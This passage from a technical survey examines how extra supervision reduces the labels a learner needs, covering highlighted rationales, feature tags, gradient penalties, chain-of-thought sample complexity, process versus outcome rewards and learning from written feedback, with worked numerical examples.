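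As a control, they deleted the highlighted phrases from the training reviews, which made an ordinary SVM less accurate. Training on only the highlighted phrases made it even less accurate, so the rest of the text also contained useful information. They did not test the method with randomly chosen phrases, which would have shown how much it gains from having extra constraints, regardless of which phrases are used.

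In a separate study, four annotators labelled some reviews with highlighting and others without. The last column gives the effort of highlighting relative to that of labelling.

| Annotator | Label only (minutes per kilobyte) | Label and highlights (minutes per kilobyte) | Relative cost of highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 3.5 |
| AX | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.9 |
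| AY | 0.42 | 1.01 | 1.4 |

If 800 highlighted reviews replace 1,600 plain ones, highlighting saves time when it takes less time per review than labelling, as it did for A1 and AX. If only 400 of the 800 need highlights, highlighting can take up to twice as long as labelling and still save time, so AY saves time too. A2, who labelled fastest, would do better to label more reviews.

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, later treated highlights as evidence rather than constraints. They modelled an annotator who knows the true parameters and uses them, with some randomness, to choose which phrases to highlight. The learner can then use the highlights to help infer those parameters.

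### Relevant features in each image

The features that matter can differ from one example to the next. *Few-Shot Learning with Per-Sample Rich Supervision* (Visotsky, Atzmon and Chechik, 2019) studies a learner that receives a list of relevant features with each training image. When the learner corrects a mistake, it adjusts the weights of those features and leaves the other weights almost unchanged.

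They proved an error bound and interpret it as reducing the effective dimension from d, the total number of features, to k, the number relevant to each example, even if the relevant features vary. This interpretation can't hold in general. Suppose each input has one relevant feature, which may be any of 1,000. The learner still has to find the weight of each feature, and it learns nothing about a feature until it sees an example in which that feature is relevant, so it needs at least about 1,000 examples. The bound still depends on d indirectly, through the length of the best weight vector, which is √1,000 if every weight is 1 or −1.

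The experiments used two existing image collections. One contained scenes, such as dining rooms, in which people had tagged the objects they saw, and the other contained birds with attributes such as a red head. The learner's features were the outputs of detectors for these objects or attributes, rather than pixels, and the tags showed which features to rely on. The table gives the accuracy with ten training images per class. As a control, another learner received the same tags but used them only to rescale the features.

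| Task | No tags | Tags used for rescaling | Tags used to select weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (41 classes) | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| Birds (50 species) | 18% | 18% | 26% |

For scenes, the learner's average error over the first five images per class was 76.1% with tags, about the same as over the first 20 without them. For birds, tags reduced the number of images needed by less than half, because the average error over the first ten images with tags was 82.8%, higher than the 80.3% over the first 20 without them.

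Visotsky and colleagues also merged the tags into one weighted list of features for each class. This worked at least as well, with an accuracy of 36% on scenes and 26% on birds. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which features matter for a class, and a teacher might be able to write that down once instead of tagging every image. They argue that tags take little effort to collect but did not measure how long tagging takes. Training the bird detectors also required attribute labels on images of 150 other species.

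### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied constraints to neural networks by penalising gradients. An annotator marks irrelevant features with a mask A, where A_nd is 1 if feature d should not matter in example n and 0 otherwise. The network minimises its ordinary training loss plus

λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_c log ŷ_nc)²,

where ŷ_nc is the predicted probability of class c and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose to shrink the irrelevant gradients rather than enlarge the relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. The penalty is soft, so a mistake in the mask does not completely exclude a useful feature.

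They tested this on artificial images of 5 by 5 pixels, with each pixel in one of four colours. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. With a mask on everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Masking the corners instead, which forced the network to rely on the top row, reduced its accuracy when it had few examples. The choice of which pixels to mask therefore matters, although the comparison did not include a penalty on every pixel, which can itself improve accuracy on new data. The successful mask was the same for every image, so the teacher only had to know that the corners are enough.

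Their other tests concern misleading features rather than the number of labels. In one, each handwritten digit had a small grey square in a corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right. A network penalised for relying on the squares got about 96% right, the same level as for digits without squares. More training labels of the same kind may not solve this problem, because the shade predicts every one of them. PAC theory does not cover this case because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

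Ross and colleagues also found a better model without an annotator's mask. They trained a network, penalised the gradients that had been largest, and trained again. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition restored the normal accuracy. An expert would still have to decide which of the resulting models relies on the right features. Ross and colleagues did not measure how long it takes to draw masks or to make this choice.

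A small gradient doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature, because it only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose a model's output jumps when the shade of the square passes the midpoint and is otherwise constant. Its gradient is zero for every square that is clearly light or clearly dark, so the penalty is zero on those images even though the output depends entirely on the square.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that training with masks marking the features an expert considered important improved accuracy when the test images differed systematically from the training images. But how far a method shifted the model's attributions towards those features poorly predicted its accuracy on the test images. A model that satisfies an attribution penalty therefore still has to be tested for accuracy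 on new data.

### Explanations that the model can look up

An explanation in ordinary language is hard to turn into a constraint, because a constraint has to be written in terms of the model, for example as a condition on its gradient. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, instead stored the explanations from the training set and let a language model, RoBERTa, retrieve the relevant ones as extra input for each prediction. The teacher does not have to explain new examples, but the model still uses the stored explanations after training.

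In their synthetic task, each input is a list of 20 integers, and the label depends on which of two numbers appears more often. The first integer is an index that stands for four numbers, and the second indicates which two of them to count. An explanation gives the index and its four numbers. The 5,000 training examples used 500 different indices, so ten examples shared each explanation. With explanations, accuracy was above 98%. Without them, it was below 65% with 5,000 examples and reached only 87% with 50,000.

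This saving depends on how easily the model can match an explanation to a new input. When the experimenters removed the index from the inputs, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. With only a few different indices, and so hundreds of examples for each, the model learned which numbers to count without any explanations. Explanations that listed only the two numbers to count would be clearer to a person, but with them the model reached only around 75% accuracy.

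One of their tests works as a control for irrelevant explanations. Each index occurred only once in training and the test inputs had new indices, so no stored explanation listed exactly the right numbers. Retrieval improved accuracy by 7.6 points when similar indices stood for similar numbers. It still improved accuracy by 4.3 points when the numbers were unrelated to the index, although the retrieved explanations then contained no information about which numbers to count. More than half of the 7.6-point gain may therefore come from something other than relevant information in the explanations.

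Retrieval did not improve accuracy on any of three datasets with explanations written by people. In the first, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all 549,367 training examples have explanations. The other two, on relations between people or things mentioned in a text, have 7,016 and 68,124 training examples, but only 203 and 169 of these, respectively, have explanations. Hase and Bansal did not measure the cost of writing any of the explanations.

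They suggest that for some tasks, a language model may already know what a person could explain to it, or be able to infer it from the input. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Newer language models know far more, which probably leaves less for this kind of explanation to add.

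## Worked steps shown with each answer

A learner given an explanation in ordinary language must work out what it implies for the next input. Worked steps are easier to use because the learner can practise reproducing them. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model for measuring how much they help. It compares chain-of-thought supervision, where each training example shows the steps and the final answer, with end-to-end supervision, where each example shows only the answer. In both cases, the learner is tested only on its final answers.

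### One rule applied many times

A rule in this model takes a string of symbols and outputs the next symbol. That symbol is added to the string, and the rule is applied to the longer string, until it has produced T symbols. The last of these is the answer, and the T−1 before it are the steps.

Suppose the symbols are 0 and 1, and the rule adds a 0 if the last two symbols are both 1 and a 1 otherwise. With T = 3 and the input 01, it adds 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 1. Under end-to-end supervision, the learner sees only that 01 leads to 1. Under chain-of-thought supervision, it sees 1, 0, 1, which gives it three labelled examples of the rule: 1 follows 01, 0 follows 011, and 1 follows 0110.

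If the learner knows that the rule adds a 1 exactly when some weighted sum of the last two symbols reaches a threshold, there are 14 candidate rules. The answer to the input 01 narrows these to six, while the steps narrow them to the correct one. The steps show what the rule adds after 01, 11 and 10, and any weighted-sum rule that fits those three results must add a 1 after 00.

### Learning from answers alone

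Let d be the VC dimension of the class of next-symbol rules. Joshi and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, dT/ε examples are enough to learn from answers alone. They also proved that for some classes every learner needs a number of examples proportional to dT. A long computation can therefore take far more examples to learn than a short one, even if both repeat a rule from the same class.

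Hanneke and colleagues describe a simple class in which this happens. Each rule has its own infinite sequence of bits. If the string so far is the beginning of that sequence, the rule adds the sequence's next bit, and otherwise it adds 0. The class has a VC dimension of only 1, because if a rule adds a 1 to a string, its sequence must begin with that string, and this determines what the rule adds to every shorter string.

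Suppose T is 1,000, each input is a block of 1 to 1,000 zeros with equal probability, and the hidden sequence is 1,000 zeros followed by coin flips. The answer for a block of t zeros is bit 1,000+t of the sequence, so one answer gives no information about the others. A learner that sees only answers has to guess on every input it hasn't seen, so it needs about 3,900 random examples to reduce its expected error to 1%.

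A worked example for t zeros shows bits t+1 to t+1,000, which include the answers for all shorter blocks. The learner now has to guess only when a new block is longer than every block it has seen. After n examples, this happens with probability at most 1/(n+1). Half the guesses are right, so 49 worked examples are enough for the same expected error.

Growth in proportion to T is the worst case. Hanneke and colleagues obtained slower rates by limiting where ones can appear in the hidden sequences. If the permitted positions are the perfect squares, counted from any starting point, the VC dimension of the class of answers is about √T, or 100 for T = 10,000. Other choices of positions give essentially any rate between constant and linear, provided the rate never decreases and its value at S+T is at most the sum of its values at S and T. They also proved that no dimension of the class of rules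 can both identify the classes with slower-than-linear growth and bound that growth.

Finite classes are an exception to the dependence on T, because repeating a rule can't create more input-to-answer functions than there are rules. The usual bound therefore holds for a computation of any length, whether the learner sees the steps or only the answers. The steps may still reduce the number of examples needed, but not because the computation is long.

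### Why the number of steps drops out

Joshi and colleagues first reduced the dependence on T from linear to logarithmic by counting possible labellings. In n worked examples, the learner can see all nT strings to which the rule added a symbol, and a class of VC dimension d can label these in at most about (nT)^d ways. With answers alone, the learner can't see the intermediate strings. Each input has up to 2^T possible continuations, so the count rises to about (n·2^T)^d. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the count. That logarithm is d·log(nT) with steps and about dT without them.

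Hanneke and colleagues then removed T altogether. For every class of next-symbol rules with a finite VC dimension, the number of worked examples needed is at most

(c/ε)·(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where c is about d·d\*, up to logarithms. Here d\* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension after the rules and the inputs swap roles. For many natural classes it is close to d, but it can be as large as 2^(d+1), or 2,048 for d = 10.

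The proof uses sample compression. The learner splits each worked example into its T next-symbol examples. It then finds a small set of rules whose majority vote reproduces every symbol in the training set, with each rule fitted to only a few of the original worked examples. Those few examples are enough to rebuild the whole vote, so the remaining ones act as test examples that the vote already predicts correctly. The number of rules in the vote depends on d\*, not on T.

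The bound still included a factor of log(1/ε) and depended on d\*, which kept it above the best one could hope for. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removed both. With two symbols, (d + log(1/δ))/ε worked examples are enough, up to a constant, even if the learner has to reproduce every step correctly. Learning to predict a single symbol takes the same number, and the result also holds when the length of the computation varies. But Li's learner is impractical because it has to build an enormous graph for every new input.

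*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the same rate with a much simpler method. The learner draws random samples from its training examples, fits one rule to each sample, and chooses each symbol by majority vote. The vote uses log₂(2T/δ) rules, rounded up, which is 16 for T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. A single rule that fits all the data can err at any of T steps, and Li showed that for some classes and ways of fitting this makes the rate worse by a factor of log T. Voting avoids this because rules fitted to different samples tend to err at different steps, so most of them are right at any one step. The constant in the proof is above 87,000, so this bound, too, describes how the number of examples needed grows rather than how many to collect.

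All these results assume that the same rule produces every step. If each step may follow a different rule, the number of worked examples needed grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, because the learner has T separate rules to find.

Steps also limit the number of mistakes when examples arrive one at a time in any order, the problem studied in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). Suppose the learner predicts the whole chain and then sees the correct one. If its answer is wrong, the string before its first wrong symbol still matches the correct chain, which shows the right next symbol. An ordinary online learner for next symbols can use that correction, so the number of wrong answers is at most the Littlestone dimension of the class of rules, whatever the value of T. This bound is infinite for some classes that are easy to learn from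 random examples, such as thresholds on the number line.

### Making the search feasible

The steps can save computation even where they save few examples. Joshi and colleagues studied rules that append a 1 when a weighted sum of the last d symbols reaches a threshold. There are finitely many such rules, and about d²/ε examples with answers alone are enough to learn one, whatever the value of T. Hanneke and colleagues showed that about d/ε examples are enough when the steps are included. Joshi and colleagues did not know whether learning from answers alone really takes more examples than learning with steps.

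The difference in computation is much clearer. Each step gives one linear inequality in the unknown weights. In the earlier example, the 0 after 011 means the two weights add up to less than the threshold, and the 1 after 01 means the last symbol's weight alone reaches it. Linear programming solves thousands of such inequalities quickly. An answer without steps gives no such inequality, because the learner doesn't know which symbols the rule was reading when it produced the answer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules from answers alone, even if it can output any form of prediction rule and only has to do slightly better than guessing.

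This hardness doesn't require very long computations. The original proof required T to grow in proportion to d. Joshi and colleagues (2026) later proved hardness for any T that grows without limit, however slowly, assuming that a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists.

### How often the steps expose a bad rule

The optimal bounds for worked examples still contain the factor 1/ε because they cover classes in which a rule that gets 1% of answers wrong also gets only 1% of chains wrong. But a rule that gives a few wrong answers often takes wrong steps much more frequently. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures this effect.

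A rule is bad if its answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For each bad rule, p is the probability that its steps and answer both match the target's on a random input. The chain-of-thought information I is −ln p for the bad rule with the largest p, which is the hardest to rule out from examples.

A bad rule matches n random worked examples with probability pⁿ, which is at most e^(−nI). The argument for finite classes in the realizable case then works with I in place of ε, and for a class of |H| rules it gives

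n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/I.

Every bad rule gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of inputs, and these expose it even without the steps, so I is never smaller than ε. Showing the steps therefore can't make the guarantee worse in the realizable case.

For 2^20 rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the sum of the logarithms is 16.9. If the steps add nothing, I is about 0.01 and the learner needs about 1,680 examples. If every bad rule produces a wrong step or answer on at least half of all inputs, I is at least 0.69 and 25 examples are enough. If the steps reveal the whole rule, I is infinite and one example is enough, as with the named feature in the 1,024-feature problem.

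Because I depends on the bad rule that is hardest to expose, a single rule can make the bound much too high. Suppose one bad rule always takes the right steps and gives wrong answers on only 1% of inputs, while the steps expose each of the other bad rules half the time. I is then about 0.01 again, and the formula gives 1,680 examples. But adding up the probabilities that each bad rule survives shows that 299 are enough. After 299 examples, the hardest rule to expose survives with probability just under 5%, and the others have almost no chance of surviving.

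Altabaa and colleagues also proved a lower bound of ln(1/δ)/I. With fewer examples, there is a probability of at least δ that some bad rule fits everything the learner has seen. For the stubborn rule the bound is 298.1, so 299 is exactly the number of examples needed to rule it out with the required confidence. When the steps expose every bad rule half the time, the lower bound is about 4 and the upper bound is 25, because the lower bound does not depend on the number of rules.

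The second lower bound does account for the number of rules and allows for noise in the steps, but it is weak when there is either no noise or a great deal of it. Without noise, a constant in its denominator is infinite, so the bound is zero. With a great deal of noise, the bound never exceeds 10 examples for 2^20 rules, even though learning would be impossible if the steps and answers were pure noise.

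For infinite classes, the VC dimension of the class of whole-chain errors replaces ln|H|, with an extra logarithmic factor. Joshi and colleagues show by a counting argument that this dimension is at most about d·log T for next-symbol rules.

### Automata and repeated thresholds

Altabaa and colleagues tested the formula on two small classes for which a computer could calculate I exactly. The first consisted of finite automata, machines that move between a few states as they read a string and accept it if they end in a particular state. The answer was whether the automaton accepted the string, and the steps were the states it visited. The learner picked a rule at random from those that fitted its examples, and the experimenters repeated this 500 times for each number of examples.

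An automaton is a table that gives the next state for every state and symbol. For a string of ten symbols, the worked steps list ten visited states, which show up to ten entries of the table, while the answer is a single bit that depends on many entries at once. At this length, the quantity I for worked steps was about 600 times as large as the corresponding quantity for answers alone when the learner had to find a rule with no errors. This ratio grew quickly with the length of the string. In measurements, worked steps reduced the number of labelled examples needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000.

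The experimenters also revealed only the first few of the ten states. The value of I rose as they revealed more states, then levelled off, so most of the benefit came from the early steps. A teacher might save effort by writing out only the beginning of each solution, but this will not work if the difficult part comes at the end.

Each rule in the second class applied a threshold to a weighted sum of the last eight symbols, with weights of −1, 0 or 1, and repeated this 16 times. The smallest possible nonzero error was about 5%, and the value of I was about 0.32. For the 6,561 rules in the class and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 37 examples with steps and about 230 without. The predicted saving was about sixfold, and the measured saving about fivefold.

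The large difference between the two results shows that the value of steps, and whether they are worth their cost, depends heavily on the task. With a fivefold saving, a worked example must cost less than five answers to be worthwhile. One of the five covers the example's own answer, which leaves four for the 15 intermediate steps, so each step must cost less than about 27% of an answer. In the example with blocks of zeros, 49 worked examples replace about 3,900 answers, but each contains 999 intermediate steps, so a step must cost less than 8% of an answer. Altabaa and colleagues describe worked examples as costly and labour-intensive to produce, but they did not measure the cost.

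### Steps that no rule in the class would take

In both simulations, the target rule produced the worked steps, and the learner could represent that rule. People don't always write down the procedure that gave them the answer, and they may use one that the learner can't represent.

Altabaa and colleagues show that worked steps can do harm when no rule in the class ever reproduces the teacher's steps, even if some rule gives every answer correctly. Every rule then gets every chain of steps wrong, so a learner that minimises the number of wrong chains may pick any of them. A learner that ignored the steps would find a good rule with the usual number of answers.

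Their bound for the agnostic case is proportional to 1/J², where J is the agnostic counterpart of I. Among rules whose answer error exceeds the lowest in the class by at least ε, J is the smallest difference between a rule's rate of wrong chains and the lowest such rate in the whole class. In the harmful case, J is zero and the bound is infinite. Because J can be smaller than ε, a learner should check on held-out answers whether training with the steps helps.

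Random slips in copying the steps have a similar effect on long chains. If each symbol independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 100 symbols has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a chain of 1,000 has a 0.004% chance. Without slips, a bad rule whose chain differs from the target's on half of all inputs gets 50 percentage points more chains wrong than the target. With slips, the gap shrinks to about 18 points for chains of 100 symbols and 0.002 points for chains of 1,000, because the target also fails to match most of the recorded chains. A learner that counts errors symbol by symbol avoids most of this problem. If the target rule reads only the last two symbols, at least 97% of the recorded symbols are still the ones it would have added.

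The steps may also come from a teacher model that is sometimes wrong. Altabaa and colleagues (2026) analyse a student that learns from such a teacher's chains on unlabelled inputs. If a fraction e of the chains are wrong, the student's error is at most 5e plus a term that shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of unlabelled inputs. If 2% of the teacher's chains are wrong, this bound never falls below 10%.

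The factor of 5 comes from the finite-sample argument. With unlimited inputs, and if the student's class contains the target rule, the student disagrees with the teacher no more often than the target rule does, which is 2% of the time. The teacher is wrong at most 2% of the time, so the student's error is at most 4%. A cited result is less encouraging for models that predict probabilities, as language models do. If no model in the class fits the data, many common training objectives leave an error, relative to the best model, that must grow with the length of the chain.

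The simulation with automata suggests that part of a chain of steps can be nearly as informative as the whole chain, but there is still no general theorem about when an efficient learner can do without the missing steps.

### Several correct ways to reach an answer

Two teachers may solve the same problem with different steps. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, proved that mixing such solutions can remove the computational benefit of seeing the steps, even if every step is correct. They used the threshold rules that linear programming can learn from a single teacher's steps.

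In the first setting, two teachers divide the inputs between them, and the learner knows who solved each training example. It can easily fit one rule to each teacher's solutions. But each rule is reliable only on the kind of input its teacher solved, and the learner doesn't know which rule to use for a new input. Under cryptographic assumptions, every efficient learner does at most negligibly better than guessing in some such case.

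In their construction, the learner never receives a useful step. The first teacher's steps are uninformative when the answer is 0, and it solves only those problems. The second teacher's steps are uninformative when the answer is 1, and it solves only those. Given the answer alone, the learner could have written out every step it receives. The learner would need the answer to a new problem to determine which teacher would have solved it.

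Real collections of solutions can have a similar structure, though they aren't designed to make the learner fail. MathInstruct, which combines 13 sets of worked solutions, has explanations in words for some questions and programs for others of a similar mathematical kind. In such a case, the learner can efficiently produce one candidate solution in each teacher's style, and with high probability one of them is a correct chain, but the learner may be unable to tell which.

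In the second setting, a randomly chosen teacher solves each problem, and the learner doesn't know which teacher it was. Sorting the solutions by teacher would remove the difficulty, because each teacher's share is then a random sample of all inputs. Without sorting, learning is hard once the number of teachers grows with the problem size, however slowly. The proof doesn't cover a fixed number of teachers, although the researchers expect that two are enough to make learning hard. In either setting, a learner with unlimited computing time can ignore the steps and learn from about d²/ε answers.

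A learner that can choose which solutions to request does much better. In the third setting, it starts with a large set of inputs and answers. In each round it picks a small batch, and a single teacher, who may change from round to round, writes out the steps for the whole batch. The learner fits one rule per batch and combines the rules by boosting, a method that concentrates on the examples earlier rules got wrong.

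If the class of answers has VC dimension D, the learner needs about D/ε answers but only about D worked solutions per round, and the number of rounds grows like log(D/ε). For D = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner needs 100,000 answers and roughly 1,200 worked solutions, ignoring constants and smaller logarithms. D can be as large as dT, so the length of the computation can matter again.

The theory of a single correct chain also does not cover tasks with many acceptable outputs. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of a theorem with several valid proofs. Their measure of error would count all but one of those proofs as wrong.

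### Marks for each step or only for the result

A teacher can also mark the learner's own attempts instead of showing it worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, outcome supervision scores only the final result of an attempt, while process supervision scores every step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. They suggest that any advantage of step scores in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the outcomes.

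This is compatible with the finding that answers alone can require T times as many examples as worked steps, because a factor of T is itself polynomial in T. For a computation of 1,000 steps, a polynomial factor could be 1,000 or a million, and either would greatly increase the cost of labelling.

The two comparisons also differ in what the learner receives. A worked solution shows the right step, while a score only rates the step the learner took. With two symbols these are equivalent, because marking one as wrong reveals the other, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 words it leaves 99,999 possibilities. Jia and colleagues also assume that the data cover the relevant attempts well enough, whereas the lower bounds for learning from answers allow the worst possible distribution of inputs. Their theorem concerns the amount of data needed, so it doesn't remove the computational barrier to learning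 threshold rules from answers alone.

Jia and colleagues also show how to obtain step scores without anyone marking the steps, if a program can check final results or complete a partial solution many times. Each step's score is its advantage, the change it makes to the expected result. If 40% of completions succeed from a certain point in a solution and 55% succeed after the next step, that step has an advantage of 15 percentage points. They proved that the advantages calculated for any policy, meaning any way of choosing steps, can serve as optimal step scores.

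This replaces human marking with what can be a large amount of computation. Even with 100 completions before the step and 100 after it, the standard error of the difference is 7 points. Scoring every step of a 1,000-step solution this way takes about 100,000 completions.

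## Written feedback on a learner's attempts

A score rates an attempt but doesn't show the learner what to change. A person can explain that in a written comment, for example that they wanted a film from the 1990s instead of the one recommended. The comment also rules out thousands of films the learner hasn't suggested yet. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives only such comments, and bound how much reward it loses while it learns.

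### Hypotheses, a verifier and a hidden reward

In each round the learner chooses an action, such as a film to recommend. Each action has a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only text about the action, never the reward. Its regret after T rounds is the total reward it would have received by always choosing the best action, minus the total it did receive.

A hypothesis is a description of the problem that determines the reward of every action and the feedback each action would get. "The user enjoys recent fantasy films" could be part of one. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses that includes the true one, and the theory makes three assumptions:

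- **Known rewards.** The learner can work out what reward each hypothesis gives to each action. It doesn't have to predict the wording of the feedback.
- **A verifier.** A function ℓ(a, o, η) measures how badly hypothesis η fits feedback o on action a, from 0 for a consistent hypothesis up to 1. Like a unit test, it can rule a hypothesis out but can't prove it true.
- **Unbiased feedback.** For every action, the true hypothesis has the lowest average verifier loss, or ties for it.

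Useless feedback can meet all three assumptions, because a verifier that accepts every hypothesis scores them all equally. Xu and colleagues therefore add the condition that feedback be reward-informative, meaning that whenever two hypotheses disagree about an action's reward, the verifier can on average distinguish them using the feedback on that action. If η is the true hypothesis and η′ a rival, the squared difference between their rewards for an action must be at most a constant times the amount by which the average verifier loss of η′ exceeds that of η.

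### How long rewards can stay in doubt

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, applies to learners that see their rewards. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which no action's reward can be determined from the rewards of the actions before it. This means that for each action, there are two hypotheses that agree about the rewards of all earlier actions but disagree about the reward of this one.

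The transfer eluder dimension uses feedback on earlier actions in place of their rewards. An action now extends the sequence if two hypotheses both fit the feedback on all earlier actions but give this action different rewards. The full definition allows discrepancies up to a tolerance ε. If feedback is reward-informative, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the eluder dimension, provided the verifier loss is multiplied by the constant in that condition. By this measure, learning from such feedback is no harder than learning from rewards.

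### A four-digit lock

Xu and colleagues apply this to finding a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, with S options for each step. A four-digit combination lock is an example, with L = 4 and S = 10. The learner receives a reward of 1 for the right code and 0 for any other.

| What the learner hears | Attempts in the worst case | Growth of the transfer eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 10,000 | S^L |
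| The first wrong position | 37 | SL |
| Which positions are right | 10 | SL |
| The first wrong position and its correct digit | 5 | L |
| The whole code | 2 | constant |

The growth rates come from Xu and colleagues, except for the third row, which follows from the same definition. In that row, the learner can try 0000, then 1111 and so on, keeping each digit once it knows it is right. After nine failures, only one digit is possible in each position, so the tenth attempt always opens the lock. The average is about 8.5 attempts, compared with 5,000 if the learner is told only right or wrong. It is therefore worth paying up to about 590 times as much for feedback on positions as for a plain verdict.

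The transfer eluder dimension can be much larger than the number of attempts a sensible learner needs. It is 33 for feedback on positions if the verifier gives a loss of 1 to every code that contradicts the feedback. The longest sequence includes wasteful attempts such as 0000, 1000 and 2000, which test one new digit at a time.

### The algorithm and its regret

The algorithm of Xu and colleagues, HELiX, repeats three steps:

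1. Keep the hypotheses whose average verifier loss is close to the lowest so far.
2. If one action is the best under every remaining hypothesis, take it.
3. Otherwise, find the remaining hypothesis that allows the highest reward and take its best action.

For the lock, each remaining code would earn a reward of 1 if it were the correct one, so HELiX tries any code that fits the feedback. If it tries 0000 and the feedback says that only the second digit is right, 729 codes remain.

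Up to constants and logarithms, its regret after T rounds is at most

T^(3/4)·(log N)^(1/4)·√d,

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The average loss per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. With a suitable verifier loss, such as a squared error, T^(3/4) improves to √T.

The general bound is very loose for small problems. A learner that is told the whole code after its first attempt makes at most one mistake, but the bound, including its constants, is below T only after about 11,000 rounds. A problem with a large dimension can also be easy. If feedback always names the best action but the rewards are otherwise arbitrary, the dimension is unbounded, yet the learner can get every attempt after the first right. The second step of HELiX handles this case.

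In the practical version of HELiX, a language model writes three hypotheses with an action for each, then scores every action under every hypothesis. Xu and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 20 Battleship maps and on Minesweeper, with at most 20 moves per game. HELiX earned more total reward over time than a prompt that asked for one line of reasoning and one action, but it used 4.0 times as many tokens in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper. A variant without the scoring step used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the simpler prompt in both games and did worse than the full method, so extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain.

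Every method received the same feedback, so these experiments compare ways of using it. They don't test whether the transfer eluder dimension predicts how many attempts a kind of feedback saves.

### Vague, false and misread feedback

If the teacher answers every attempt at the lock, including the right one, with "not quite", all codes fit the feedback equally well. The feedback is therefore still unbiased, but it is no longer reward-informative. The transfer eluder dimension is infinite because the learner could repeat one attempt forever without finding out its reward.

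Feedback can also be vague but still useful. Suppose the learner guesses 0000 and is told that one digit is right, but not which one. That leaves 2,916 possible codes, instead of the 729 that would remain if the learner knew which digit was right. All the assumptions still hold, but the learner may need more attempts.

False feedback can break the assumption of unbiasedness. If the code is 4071 but the teacher always responds as if it were 5071, the wrong code fits all the feedback. HELiX then discards the true code and tries 5071 in every later round, earning no reward. As with named features, random errors do less harm than repeated ones. If the teacher misreports each position independently a fifth of the time, the true code still has the lowest average loss, and the learner can find it with more feedback.

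The learner can also misread accurate feedback. If misreading raises the true hypothesis's average loss to as much as Δ above the lowest of any hypothesis, the regret bound grows by a term of order √Δ in every round, and this term does not shrink over time. If Δ is 1%, that term is about a tenth of the maximum reward per round, ignoring constants.

Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates in 96% of steps. The theoretical algorithm never restores a discarded hypothesis, so if it had an independent 4% chance of losing the true one at each step, it would still have it after 20 steps only 44% of the time. The practical version avoids this problem by generating new hypotheses every turn.

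Language models may also fail to act on good feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a helper model with access to near-complete reference answers commented on a solver model's mistakes, and the solver tried again. Solvers often failed to correct their answers, and most of the remaining errors occurred because the solver did not use the feedback, rather than because the feedback was poor.

A learner can guard against misreading feedback by testing each interpretation before relying on it. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) assume that a user has K hidden requirements from a list of H candidates. Their algorithm, TRACE, tentatively adds one candidate to the requirements it has already accepted and tries several actions that satisfy them all. It keeps the candidate only if no feedback contradicts the new set.

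If the learner can only recognise contradictions, the number of tests it needs grows like H, the number of candidates. If it can also extract a missing requirement from informative feedback with probability p, the number of tests grows like K/p, where K is the number of requirements. For 1,000 candidates, four requirements and p = ½, that is about eight tests instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that the learner never extracts a false requirement, though it may miss a real one.

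In a film recommendation task, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time with up to 20 recommendations and 86% with up to 60. Prompting methods given the same feedback reached at most 42% and 48%. When Li and colleagues corrupted the extracted requirements in separate tests, TRACE handled the errors better than a method that accepted the requirements directly, as long as TRACE could still detect contradictions reliably.

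### Attempts are not labels

These theorems count attempts, and somebody has to read and answer each one. An ordinary label for the lock would be the code itself, which contains more information than any comment on which digits are right. The exponential saving is relative to a teacher who says only "right" or "wrong", so it doesn't imply that the learner needs fewer ordinary labels.

Written feedback can still be the better choice when correct answers take a lot of work to write. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe it as more informative than a one-bit reward and less work to provide than a full demonstration. They train models to do without the feedback at test time, partly through self-distillation.

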